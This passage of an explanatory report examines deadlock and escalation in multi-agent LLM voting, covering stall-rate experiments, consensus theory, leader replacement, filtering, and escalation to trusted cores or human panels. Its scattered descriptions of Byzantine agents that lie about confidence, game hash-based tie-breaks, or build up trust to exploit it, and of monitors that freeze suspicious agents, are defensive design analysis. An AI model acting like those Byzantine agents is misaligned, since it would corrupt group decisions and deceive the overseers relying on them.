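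Long discussions added little new content. Over the ten rounds, messages grew 84% longer, while their similarity to those of the previous round rose to about 90%. Open disagreement was rare throughout, so a stalled discussion may look like a polite, increasingly wordy conversation.

In *Your Token Is Gone*, Xing, Wang and Yu (2026) deliberately created a deadlock, aiming to waste automated scammers' computing budgets by luring them into endless work. They gave three agents an unsolved mathematical problem and incompatible standards for accepting an answer. A formalist accepted only a mathematical derivation, an engineer wanted working code, and a skeptic looked for an unresolved assumption and rejected early agreement. The agents had to agree unanimously and failed to do so in 50 rounds. With cooperative standards, the same three roles agreed in one round and used about 1% as much computing.

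This shows that criteria alone can produce a deadlock, but not how often they do, because the designers ruled out agreement in advance. But the cooperative version also gave agents a fixed marker for approving an answer, and when Xing and colleagues removed it in a trial run, cooperative agents went on for 50 rounds too. A group therefore also needs an agreed way to register that it has finished. When the experimenters stopped the conflicting version at the first sign of evasion or completion, two of three runs ended early. One ended in the second round because the skeptic produced a completion marker, so even an agent told to object did not do so reliably.

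Agents representing stakeholders in ethical dilemmas can reach a similar impasse without such orders. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three agents debated on behalf of different parties and then received a draft compromise. At least two agents accepted it in every debate, but never all three, because each demanded a different change. The stall rate would therefore be 0% if two acceptances were enough and 100% if all three were required. A later version of the procedure incorporated the agents' demands into the proposal, and all 60 debates in a follow-up test ended in agreement.

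### Newer models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. A test from October 2026 includes a frontier model released that year, and its results are much better. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) connected 36 agents in a network and told them to agree on red or blue. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue, and each could see only its neighbours' choices. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group agreed on the other one, and nothing if the group had not agreed within 50 rounds.

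OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached unanimity in 129 of 180 games, or 72%. Six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%, even though some of their games let every agent message the whole network and none of ChatGPT's did. Human groups in comparable experiments succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions.

The shape of the network still mattered. ChatGPT failed in all 30 games where the agents were arranged in nine tight clusters of four and could not exchange messages. It succeeded in 86% of the other 150 games. In a tight cluster, an agent whose neighbours all agree with it cannot tell that the next cluster has settled on the other colour.

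Jones and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's success partly to lower stubbornness, meaning it spent less time on its preferred colour while most of its neighbours showed the other. It also followed the majority more consistently. Both habits help when any agreement is better than none, but they would be less desirable in the server group, where an agent that has found a fault in the update should not drop its objection because six others missed it.

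Frontier models also rarely stall on easy questions. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes debates on school-level maths problems among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three models from different companies. Of these debates, 1.5% ended without consensus and another 0.5% hit the limit on rounds.

No published test seems to combine a 2026 frontier model, around ten agents and a threshold near seven, so the stall rate of such a group, like the one in charge of the servers, is still unmeasured.

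### Why the rates differ so much

| Experiment | Agents | Needed for success | Limit | Ended without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues, no Byzantine agents | 4, 8 or 16 | Two-thirds vote to stop, all on one valid number | 50 rounds | 58.4% |
| Kaesberg and colleagues, unanimous consensus on MMLU | 3 | All agree with one answer | 5 turns | At most 2.7% |
| Kaesberg and colleagues, approval voting on MMLU | 3 | One answer has the most approvals | 5 turns | 59% |
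| Jones and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.6-sol | 36 | All on one colour | 50 rounds | 28% |
| Jones and colleagues, older open models | 36 | All on one colour | 50 rounds | 92.4% |
| *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, maths problems | 3 | A judge model finds consensus | 8 rounds | 2% |
| Xing and colleagues, conflicting criteria | 3 | All accept the answer | 50 rounds | 100% |

Group size accounts for some of the spread, but the order of speaking may matter as much. When the Llama agents discussed a question, the first one proposed an answer and the second could simply agree. In the number game, all the agents proposed at once and had no reason to prefer one number over another. A tendency to agree can end a discussion in one turn, but it can also make agents that propose simultaneously keep switching to each other's proposals, and it can produce a tie when they may approve any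 number of options. None of these experiments ran both kinds of task on the same agents, so they don't show how much each factor contributes.

The stopping rule can itself cause stalls. The frontier-model debates used a statistical test that keeps collecting evidence until it clearly favours either consensus or no consensus. On MMLU questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the limit because the observations barely distinguished between the two possibilities, so the test could not conclude. The timeouts alone would therefore have wrongly suggested a severe deadlock.

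A timeout may also cut off a group that was merely slow, though the evidence suggests this is uncommon. In the colour game, most successful groups agreed within 30 rounds, and groups that had not agreed by then usually made little further progress, except for ChatGPT's clustered groups. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulation of jury deliberations, handles the problem by declaring a hung jury only after three voting rounds in which no juror changes its vote. Juries running on GPT-4o typically stopped after 44 to 64 turns, far short of the limit of 150. Telling jurors to be open-minded tripled the rate of vote changes for Llama 4 Scout but had no effect on GPT-4o, though each condition had only three runs.

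These findings suggest that the company's choice of procedure could greatly change how often the server group stalls. If the ten agents speak in turn, they may well follow the first speaker and reach seven votes almost immediately. If they vote privately before any discussion, the 46% stall rate calculated earlier is probably a better estimate.

### Quick agreement and good decisions

When seven agents follow the first speaker, their votes may reflect only one opinion. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that their agents often refined the first agent's answer instead of offering their own. When each agent had to write its own answer first, and could later see the others' solutions but not discuss them, accuracy on a test of multi-step reasoning rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. More rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy on the same test.

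The faster rules did better on some tests and worse on others. With the larger Llama model, consensus beat voting by about 2.6 percentage points on a hard knowledge test, but on a reading test it scored 56.4 out of 100 and voting scored 69.9. A designer could not have worked out from a low stall rate which rule to use for which task.

Kaesberg and colleagues also showed agents a final answer and asked whether they wanted to challenge it. The agents challenged deliberately wrong answers 75% of the time, so they could often recognise a mistake. But they were less likely to challenge their group's answer when they could read the discussion that had led to it, and the challenge rate fell by 60% on the multi-step reasoning questions.

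Agents can lose information while reaching agreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes one discussion of a controversial issue in which the share of the original facts retained by the group fell from 100% to 40%. One agent kept only 28.6% of its facts and reversed its position, apparently because it had lost the facts supporting its earlier view. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows how a group could go from six votes to seven without anyone finding a better argument.

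Separate models that never talk to each other can also agree for poor reasons. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had models from three companies, including Claude Opus 5, diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed with each other far more than with the consensus of human raters. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored between 0.52 and 0.60 against the human consensus, below the 0.70 target the researchers had set in advance. The two human raters initially agreed with each other at only 0.59, so their consensus is an imperfect standard. Even so, someone who saw only the agreement between models would have overestimated how closely they matched human judgement.

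## When should a group stop waiting, and what can it try first?

When an agent hasn't voted, the others can't tell whether it has crashed or is still working on its answer. If they stop waiting too soon, they lose a vote that was on its way, but if they wait indefinitely, one crashed agent can hold up the whole group. The group faces a similar choice when every agent has voted and they still disagree, because another round might or might not change the result. The company can try several remedies before it hands the matter to a trusted core or lowers the threshold.

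### Why no waiting rule is perfect

A famous theorem shows that the problem of the silent agent has no complete solution. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered a group of programs that must agree on 0 or 1, under these assumptions:

- Every message arrives exactly once, but it may take any length of time.
- Programs may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts.
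- One program may crash without notice, but none lies.
- Each program is deterministic, so the same state and the same message always lead to the same next step.
- Both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes, and no two programs may decide differently.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee that even one program ever decides.

A situation is bivalent if the group could still reach either outcome, and univalent if only one outcome remains possible. The first step of the proof shows that at least one starting situation is bivalent. Suppose instead that every starting situation led to a fixed outcome. One could then line up starting situations so that each differs from the next in only one program's initial value. Somewhere in the line, a situation that always leads to 0 would be next to one that always leads to 1. If the program whose value differs crashes at once, the others must decide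 without it. They have no information that distinguishes the two situations, so they would reach the same outcome in both, which contradicts the assumption that one always leads to 0 and the other to 1.

The second step shows that the group can always remain undecided a little longer. Take a bivalent situation and any message waiting for a program p. Suppose delivering this message would settle the outcome, whatever happened before it. Then there would be two situations, one step apart, where delivering the message settles the outcome as 0 in one and 1 in the other. If another program takes the step between them, that step and the delivery can happen in either order with the same result, so the same situation would have to lead to both 0 and 1. If p takes the step, the others must be able to decide without p, in case it has crashed. But p may only be slow, and its delayed steps could still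 settle the outcome either way. Both cases are contradictory, so some order of events delivers the message and leaves the outcome open.

Repeating the second step for each program in turn produces an endless run in which every message arrives and no program crashes, yet none decides. Such a run is possible because any program might crash, so the others must be ready to go on without a silent member.

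The server group can have the same problem at a deadline. Suppose six agents have voted to install the update, three have voted against, and the tenth hasn't voted. Each agent keeps its own count and clock. If the tenth agent votes for the update just before the deadline, some agents may count seven votes and install it, while others count only six and don't. To avoid this, the agents would have to agree on whether the vote arrived in time, which is another agreement problem. A central vote counter could decide, but only while it kept running.

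The theorem rules out a guarantee that the group will reach a decision, but it doesn't imply that stalls are common. Fischer and colleagues also give a procedure that always works if a majority of the programs are alive at the start and none crashes later. For more general cases, they suggest requiring a decision only with probability 1, or making more realistic assumptions about timing.

Randomness can help with livelock too. In the number game described earlier, two agents holding 10 and 20 could keep swapping numbers forever. If each tossed a coin to decide whether to keep its number or adopt the other's, they would have a 1 in 2 chance of matching in each round, and only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still disagreeing after ten rounds. A language model's answers also vary at random, but that variation can't be relied on to end a livelock unless the procedure makes use of it.

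### Timeouts that are allowed to be wrong

Most practical systems make an assumption about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, described two versions, either of which makes agreement possible. In one, messages never take longer than some limit, but nobody knows the limit in advance. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, for instance once a network fault has cleared.

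The procedure must never produce conflicting decisions, however late messages arrive, and must reach a decision once delays stay within a limit. A group of ten can still withstand three Byzantine agents. If agents can only crash, a group needs N ≥ 2f + 1 members to withstand f crashes, so ten agents can withstand four. Signed messages would let the group withstand more Byzantine agents only if the agents knew the limit on delays from the start.

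Guessing the limit is dangerous because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, if the guess is too low, the procedure may soon treat every working machine as faulty. Designers therefore often lengthen the wait after each failure. If replies take up to 40 seconds and the agents wait 5, 10, 20 and then 40 seconds, the fourth wait is long enough, even though nobody knew the limit beforehand.

A group should also treat a timeout as a suspicion that it can reverse. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, traced such impossibility results to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from a "very slow" one, and showed that a group can reach agreement even when its failure detectors make mistakes. The server group can stop waiting for an agent and move on to the next step without expelling the agent or cancelling its vote.

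Language models need unusually flexible timeouts. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed three models from different companies. On competition maths problems, the fastest model in each round took 5.8 seconds on average and the slowest took 370.6, which is 64 times as long. On easier school problems, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in the rest, so removing one slow model would not have fixed the delays.

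### Replacing the leader

Sometimes the whole group is waiting for one member. If a single agent is responsible for putting updates to a vote and it crashes, the other nine have nothing to vote on. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* handles this by replacing the leader while keeping the threshold unchanged. In a group of ten machines, the procedure works as follows:

1. A machine that is waiting for the group to carry out a request starts a timer.
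2. If the timer runs out, the machine stops taking part under the current leader. It sends the others a call for the next leader, along with evidence of any requests that had already gathered enough support to be on the way to a decision.
3. The next leader comes from a fixed rotation. It takes over once it has calls from seven machines, including itself, and it shows those calls to everyone.
4. The new leader again proposes any request that the group may already have decided.
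5. If the new leader fails too, the machines move on to the next one and double the wait.

The fourth step prevents a change of leader from undoing a decision. Any decision needed seven machines, and the new leader has heard from seven. Any two groups of seven share at least one honest machine, which reports the request to the new leader. Byzantine machines can't depose a good leader on their own, because an honest machine whose timer is still running joins the call for a new leader only after four others have made it.

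These precautions add little delay when nothing goes wrong. A file service that Castro and Liskov built with their algorithm ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one without copies.

The delay grows when several bad leaders come in a row. With three Byzantine agents and a fixed rotation, the group reaches an honest leader by the fourth turn at the latest. If the first wait is one minute and the wait doubles each time, three bad leaders delay the group by 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 minutes. In a random order, the chance that the first three leaders are all Byzantine is only 1 in 120, but an attacker who knows the rotation could target the agents whose turn is next.

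*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes a design without a leader. Worker agents answer a question in parallel, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. A few absurd scores therefore have limited influence. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

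In a simulation of the worst case, this design took about 221 seconds however many agents were Byzantine, while the delay in two leader-based designs grew almost in proportion to the number of bad leaders. The simulation assumed a known limit on message delays, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. The design also found correct answers to 71 of 100 exam questions, compared with 64 for leader-based voting with a two-thirds threshold and 50 with a majority threshold. Jo and Park assumed that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, so the comparison exaggerates the design's usual advantage. It does illustrate one benefit of a high threshold, because the worst proposal that can pass under a two-thirds rule is better than the worst that can pass under a majority rule.

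The evaluators become the weak point. In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when there were six Byzantine evaluators but the attacker's answer when there were seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority.

Replacing the leader or going without one would not end an honest six-to-four disagreement about the update. A new leader could help only by proposing something different.

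### When is an agreement stable?

A group can also stop too early when it already has enough votes for a majority. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents working on a number puzzle whose correct answer is 13. In the first round, they answer 17, 17 and 13, so a system that acts on the first majority would return 17. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one notices its mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13, which gives the correct majority.

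Their protocol, Aegean, therefore has two settings, α and β. An answer needs the support of at least α agents for β rounds in a row. If the majority moves to a different answer, the count of rounds starts again. With α = 2 and β = 2, the group cannot adopt 17, because the majority for it lasts only one round. The majority for 13 must last one more round before the group commits to it. As soon as an answer meets the conditions, Aegean cancels any work still in progress, so the group doesn't wait for its slowest member.

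Three agents solved school maths problems with these results:

| Rounds of agreement required (β) | Accuracy | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 4.8 seconds |
| 2 | About 98% | Between the two |
| 3 | About 98% | Between the two |
| 4 | About 98% | 9.7 seconds |

The second round of agreement accounts for the whole gain. Raising the number of agents that had to agree was less useful. In a group of five models working on olympiad problems, accuracy was close to zero when one answer was enough and about 43% when three agents had to agree. Requiring four or five did not improve accuracy further and took up to 26% longer.

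Aegean includes a proof that successive answers never get worse, but the proof assumes that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The evidence offered for this assumption shows large improvements but falls short of it. On competition maths problems, a small Llama model improved from 3% to 54.4% after seeing answers from DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 70% on its own. The protocol also covers only agents that crash, not agents that lie.

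A stability test filters out accidental majorities but not correlated errors. For the server group, requiring seven votes in two successive rounds would be useful if the agents exchanged reasons in between, because without new information the second round may only repeat the first.

### Filtering out extreme proposals

If a few agents keep a group from agreeing on a number, the others can ignore the most extreme proposals. Suppose the ten server agents are choosing how many days to test each update, and up to three of them are Byzantine. The proposals, in order, are 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 50. Each honest agent drops the three lowest and the three highest, which leaves 3, 3, 4 and 4.

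Every remaining number lies within the range of the honest proposals. If a remaining number were higher than every honest proposal, the three discarded above it would be too, which would require four Byzantine agents. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (June 2026) tested this filter on 15 honest agents that had to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. They ran on a small Llama model, and the Byzantine agents pushed towards the two ends of the range. One series of runs set the filter to the true number of Byzantine agents. A second series always dropped six values from each end, as a cautious designer might do without knowing the true number. Each figure comes from ten runs:

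| Byzantine agents | First series: no filter | First series: exact filter | Second series: no filter | Second series: filter set to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% agreed | Not needed | 60% agreed | 100% agreed |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when no agents were Byzantine, probably because it narrowed the agents' choices. Extra rounds were a poor substitute for the filter. Without it, groups with six Byzantine agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds, and groups with nine agreed in only one of 30 runs.

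Ten runs leave wide uncertainty, but an improvement from 10% to 100% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, this attack was easy to stop, because the filter removes exactly the values the attackers proposed. A Byzantine agent that alternates between 3 and 4 days would pass the filter and might keep the other agents changing their values.

The honest agents also had no preference about the number. If the security agent proposes 0 days because attackers are already exploiting the hole, the filter discards the best-informed proposal. And a yes-or-no question has no middle values to keep. Dropping three votes from each end of a six-to-four vote leaves three votes for the update and one against. This makes the six-vote majority the winner by discarding most of the objections, without producing a compromise.

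For questions with checkable answers, agents can filter answers by quality instead. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had each agent score the others' answers, discard up to a set number of the lowest-scoring ones, and revise its own answer using the rest. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker. On 100 maths problems, a majority vote of the honest agents was right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 38% to 49% under a rival method that relied on agents' self-reported confidence. The attacker exploited the rival method by always claiming complete confidence.

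These figures measure accuracy, not how often groups agree. They also show that accuracy can fall even with filtering. In another test, four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol solved every competition problem on their own. After six rounds of discussion with three attackers, their accuracy was 93% with filtering and 10% with the rival method. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. An agent scoring plans for the servers would have no answer key to check its judgement against.

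### Remedies for a real disagreement

When every agent has answered and the votes still fall short, the group has several other options that leave authority with its ten members:

| Remedy | When it can help | Effect on a settled six-to-four vote |
|---|---|---|
| More discussion | Some agents have facts or arguments that others lack | None |
| A redrafted or split proposal | The objections concern only part of the plan | May win a seventh vote |
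| A ranked ballot or runoff | Three or more options divide the votes | None |
| A random tie-break | Two options have equal support | Would give four votes the same chance as six |
| Accepting the default | Doing nothing is safe for now | The servers stay as they are |

Discussion works best when one agent has a better argument and the others can recognise it. In experiments by Ruan and colleagues, the small Llama model changed 64 of its 100 answers on a broad knowledge test after seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer. Groups took an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on school maths and 4.1 on competition maths, so a fixed limit of three rounds would be wasteful for school maths and too short for much of competition maths. But Kaesberg and colleagues found that extra rounds can slightly lower accuracy. Extra rounds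 are also unlikely to help if the agents want different things.

Redrafting can deal with objections that discussion can't remove. In the earlier example, four agents insist on updating every server at once and four insist on a gradual update. A plan that first tests the update on a spare machine that serves no customers, then updates all the servers together, might satisfy both camps. In *Narration-of-Thought*, adding the agents' demands to the draft ended the impasse. If agents object to one update in a package, the group can split the proposal, provided the remaining updates work without it. Either approach gives influence to the agent that writes the new draft, so the company may want to let agents from each side take turns drafting.

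A ranked ballot can show support that a single-choice vote misses. Suppose three agents prefer to install the update now, five prefer next week and two prefer to skip it. No option has seven votes. If the two that prefer to skip it rank "next week" second, eliminating "skip" gives "next week" seven votes without any agent changing its preference. With only two options, a ranking contains no more information than a vote. A runoff may also leave every option short of seven votes, and a rule that declares the leading option the winner anyway lowers the threshold.

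A coin toss is a good way to break a real tie. If all ten agents are equally reliable, a five-to-five vote provides no evidence for either option, so a fair coin is as accurate as any other method that looks only at the votes. It is also quick and hard to influence, as long as no agent controls the coin. Jo and Park break ties with a hash, a number that a standard formula computes from a text and that changes unpredictably when the wording changes. They hash each answer together with the latest entry in a shared record, and the answer with the largest number wins. If an agent can see that entry before it answers, it could try small changes of wording until its answer gets a large number. The company can prevent this by drawing the random element only after all the answers are final.

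Accepting the default may be the best choice when waiting does little harm. The agents can leave the servers alone, record that they reached no decision, and agree to reopen the question on a set date or after an event such as a report of a new attack. Without such a trigger, the default can become permanent by accident. Accepting the default also favours any agent that already preferred it.

### Who may declare a deadlock?

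If one agent can declare a deadlock, a single Byzantine agent can force the group into its next procedure whenever it likes. If all ten must agree that they are deadlocked, a single agent can prevent this. Let k be the number of agents that must join the declaration. In the server group, two conditions narrow the choice:

- The blocking minority of four should not be able to stall a vote and then declare the deadlock alone, so k must be at least five.
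- The blocking minority should not be able to prevent the declaration either. The other six must therefore be enough, so k can be at most six.

The first condition also protects the group against three Byzantine agents acting alone. Requiring five agents instead of six lets either side of a five-to-five tie make the declaration without the other's help.

Vote thresholds alone don't prevent abuse. If six agents want to install the update and know that six votes will be enough after a deadlock, they have a reason to declare one after the first vote. The company can add an objective test for deadlock, such as a minimum number of votes held or, as in *12 Angry AI Agents*, several rounds without a change.

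The right number of rounds depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that another vote produces a decision, c the cost of holding it, including the delay, and G the amount by which the group's own decision would be better than the result of the next remedy. Another vote is worthwhile if

p × G > c.

Suppose that in half of all groups, the votes vary at random from round to round, while in the other half, the agents have settled views. As before, each agent is right 65% of the time, so a first vote fails 46% of the time in either kind of group. After that, the first kind has a 54% chance of deciding on every new vote and the second has none. Each further failure makes it more likely that the group has settled views:

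| Failed votes so far | Chance that the votes still vary | Chance that the next vote decides (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 2.3% |

If another vote costs £20 and a decision by the group is worth £400 more than the next remedy, another vote is worthwhile only if p exceeds 5%. The company should then declare a deadlock after the fourth failed vote. If a security hole makes each delay cost £80, p has to exceed 20%, and the company should stop after the second failed vote. A better remedy also justifies an earlier declaration, because it reduces G. The starting figure of one half is an assumption, which the company could replace with an estimate from its records of past votes.

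The agents must also close the old vote before they start the next procedure. Otherwise, a delayed seventh vote could install the update just as the trusted core rejects it. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes a similar precaution for changing leaders, in which machines stop taking part under the old leader when they call for a new one. In the server group, seven agents could first confirm that they will cast no more votes on the old proposal and report the votes they have already cast. At least four of the seven are honest and will keep to this, so at most six agents could still vote, one fewer than the proposal needs.

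## How does escalation to a trusted core work, and when does it decide better?

After the ten agents' vote fails, the company can hand the update to its trusted core of four members, three of whom must agree. This improves on the group's judgement only if the core has something the group lacked, such as greater skill, new information or a tendency to make different mistakes.

### Choosing the members

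The company could fill the four seats in several ways:

| Method | In the server company | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | An engineer names four agents or people | Can bring in outsiders | Depends on one person's judgement |
| Election | The ten agents vote for four members | The agents have a say in who overrules them | The larger side may win every seat |
| Track record | The four with the most correct past decisions | Rewards accuracy | Needs many decisions with known results |
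| Stake | The four whose owners deposit the most money, which they lose for misconduct | Makes misconduct expensive | Selects for wealth |
| Lot | Four drawn at random | Hard to influence | No more skilled than average |

Electing the core after the deadlock may achieve nothing. If every agent can vote for four candidates, the six that want the update can fill all four seats from their own side, and the core will approve it. Electing the core in advance reduces this problem, because the agents don't yet know which updates will divide them.

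Selecting agents by track record is difficult because a small number of past results can't reliably separate skill from luck. Suppose all ten agents are equally good, each right 65% of the time, and the company has twenty past decisions with known results. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent got 17 or more right is 36%. The company would mistake that agent for an expert with at least 85% accuracy. Known results are also scarce, since nobody finds out whether a rejected update would have worked.

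### What triggers escalation, and what the core may do

A case can go to the core after a tie, a set number of failed votes, a deadline or a single objection. In *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2025), a deliberation counts as hung if it exceeds a time limit or too few honest participants remain. The system then adds the problem to a list of hung problems but doesn't pass it to anyone who could decide it. The condition about honest participants is hard to apply because software can't easily tell which participants are honest.

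AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, gives its customers similar advice. *Multi-agent orchestration* recommends a dedicated arbiter that acts only when agents conflict and escalates to people when it cannot resolve the conflict. It also suggests keeping the arbiter's rules separate from its code and recording every decision. This guidance comes from a vendor and includes no measurements of how well such arbiters decide.

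The core's powers matter as much as its membership. A core that can decide freely can write a new plan, such as testing the update on a spare machine first. A narrower rule lets it choose only among options that the agents submitted, much as the judge in *iMAD* (2025) must pick from a fixed list. This rule prevents the core from imposing a plan that nobody discussed, but also from fixing two bad ones.

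A core that can only veto or pause cannot break the six-to-four deadlock. The group has passed nothing to veto, and a pause leaves the servers as they are, which is already the default outcome. These powers are useful for stopping a decision the group has already made.

The core may also fail to decide. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a language-model adjudicator that scores the challenger and the defender of a claim on logic and ethics. It declares a winner only if the weighted scores differ by at least a threshold τ, and otherwise returns "unresolved". With τ = 0.2, weighted scores of 0.7 and 0.6 would be unresolved. A higher τ avoids decisions based on small differences but leaves more cases for the next step.

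### A four-stage design

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes a full sequence of this kind for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. When an agent submits a new item, it goes through up to four stages:

1. The system accepts the item if no established agent objects within a set period, for example three hours for ordinary topics and six for sensitive ones.
2. An objection leads to a discussion, which reviewers may skip, and then a secret vote. Each reviewer votes +1, 0 or −1, and the system multiplies each vote by that reviewer's weight and adds up the results. A high enough total accepts the item, provided enough reviewers took part, and a low enough total rejects it.
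3. If the total falls in between, a trusted agent or a panel of such agents makes a binding decision.
4. If someone contests that decision, the system freezes the item and refers it to human administrators.

The first stage counts silence as consent, so agents that approve everything have no influence and absent agents cannot block anything. In the server group, the same rule would keep missing votes from causing stalls, but it could also let the group install an update that no agent had checked.

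The voting weights come from each agent's record. An agent's local reputation is

r = α / (α + β),

where α and β both start at 1. The system adds to α for good outcomes, such as an accepted contribution or a vote that matched the final decision, and to β for bad ones. If each outcome adds 1, an agent with 17 good outcomes and 3 bad ones has r = 18/22 = 0.82. While an agent is inactive, α and β shrink by the same factor. This leaves r unchanged but gives later outcomes more influence.

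The system also calculates a global trust score t, which is high for agents that other trusted agents have agreed with. The calculation gives a head start to agents that administrators endorse. The final weight is

w = γr + (1 − γ)t,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance, and upper and lower limits keep any agent from having too much influence or none. The trust scores of all agents add up to 1, so in a population of 100 the average t is only 0.01, while r starts at 0.5. Unless a designer rescales t, the local reputation will account for almost all of the weight.

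That reputation measures agreement with past decisions, so agents that vote with the majority gain weight even if the majority is often wrong. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for this system is circular, because it shows that honest agents gain influence only if they already hold most of the weight.

The arbiter's task also fits honest disagreements poorly. Johnson wants arbiters to judge conduct by asking whether the discussion was fair, whether the agents addressed all arguments and whether anyone manipulated the process. In the six-to-four vote on the update, an arbiter could find that everyone had behaved well and still have no reason to prefer either side.

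Johnson also sketches an argument that every item eventually reaches a final state. Each stage has a deadline, and each item can go through only a limited number of disputes and resubmissions, so the total wait is limited. But another rule in the same design conflicts with this argument. When a dispute runs past its deadline, the system freezes the item for administrators, who have no deadline, so the process is certain to end only if they act.

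### What the simulation tested

Johnson tested parts of this design on 100 simulated agents, which followed simple programmed behaviours and did not use language models. In the moderate scenario, 40% were honest and 10% malicious. In the stress scenario, 25% were honest and 20% malicious. The rest included agents that approved everything, malfunctioned, copied the voter with the highest reputation, or built up trust in order to exploit it later. They reviewed 1,000 items per run, half of them good, and Johnson ran each setting 30 times. Precision is the share of accepted items that were good:

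| Method | Precision, moderate | Precision, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol as simulated | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Weighted vote without discussion | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One agent with a high reputation decides everything | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

These results don't measure the effect of arbitration, because the simulation left out the objection period and the arbiter and resolved unclear votes by timeout. The protocol's lead over majority vote came from hiding agents' votes from each other and weighting them by reputation. When agents could see each other's votes, precision fell by more than eight percentage points in both scenarios. Without reputation weights, it fell by 3.2 points in the moderate scenario and 6.9 in the stress scenario.

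The single decision-maker, the closest thing in the simulation to a trusted core, did worse than majority vote. It also accepted fewer of the good items, 84% compared with 97% in the moderate scenario. This is only weak evidence against a core of four, because the single agent decided every item, not just the contested ones, and no colleague could outvote it. The result does show that a high reputation is a poor guarantee of good decisions when some agents build up trust to abuse it.

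Johnson also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the reputation-weighted method matched the platform's verdict 99.5% of the time, and majority vote matched it 98.0% of the time. On notes with more than 200 ratings, majority vote did better, with 98.2% against 95.0%. These gaps are about three notes out of 198 and seven out of 222, and the platform's verdict may itself be wrong. Still, the pattern makes sense, because giving some voters extra weight should help most when there are few votes.

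### Mediators, committees and freezes

Anbang Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a shorter sequence for agents that negotiate how to divide a job. (This is not the Ruan behind the Aegean protocol.) If the agents fail to agree within a time limit, a mediator agent restates the disputed points and asks for new offers. If they still disagree, a committee of people can issue a binding instruction, overrule the agents on specific points or cancel the job.

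The mediator gives the group a chance to settle the matter itself, which saves the committee's time. In the server group, it might notice that both sides would accept an update with a spare-machine test. Cancelling a job is a useful last resort, but cancelling the server update would leave the security hole open. Ruan says the sequence prevents indefinite stalls, though this again depends on the committee giving an answer. The working paper illustrates its wider design with an imagined financial settlement and does not test the escalation steps.

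*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a related proposal, gives people power over agents that belong to many different owners. A monitoring program called the Guardian compares each agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and automatically freezes suspicious work. A human Override Panel can then lift the freeze, impose one of its own, punish an agent's owner or change the system's basic rules. The panel needs at least five members to act, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. No member may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type, and members with ties to a participating agent are excluded.

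These powers are mainly for stopping harmful actions. When too few agents vote on a proposal, they may revise and resubmit it once, but it doesn't go to the panel. The server company would therefore have to add a rule giving the panel authority over deadlocked votes.

Ruan and Zhang say that their experiments are still in progress and that all their claims are hypotheses. They predict, for example, that the panel will act within two rounds of voting after an alert about coordinated voters. Their planned experiment uses a program with fixed rules in place of human panel members, so even a successful result won't show how well people would perform.

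### How accurate is a core of four?

Although these designs lack direct tests, the accuracy of a core under simple assumptions is easy to calculate. Suppose each member is right with probability p, independently of the others. The core decides correctly if three or four members are right, so

P(right) = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p).

It decides wrongly if three or four are wrong, and ties if two are right and two are wrong:

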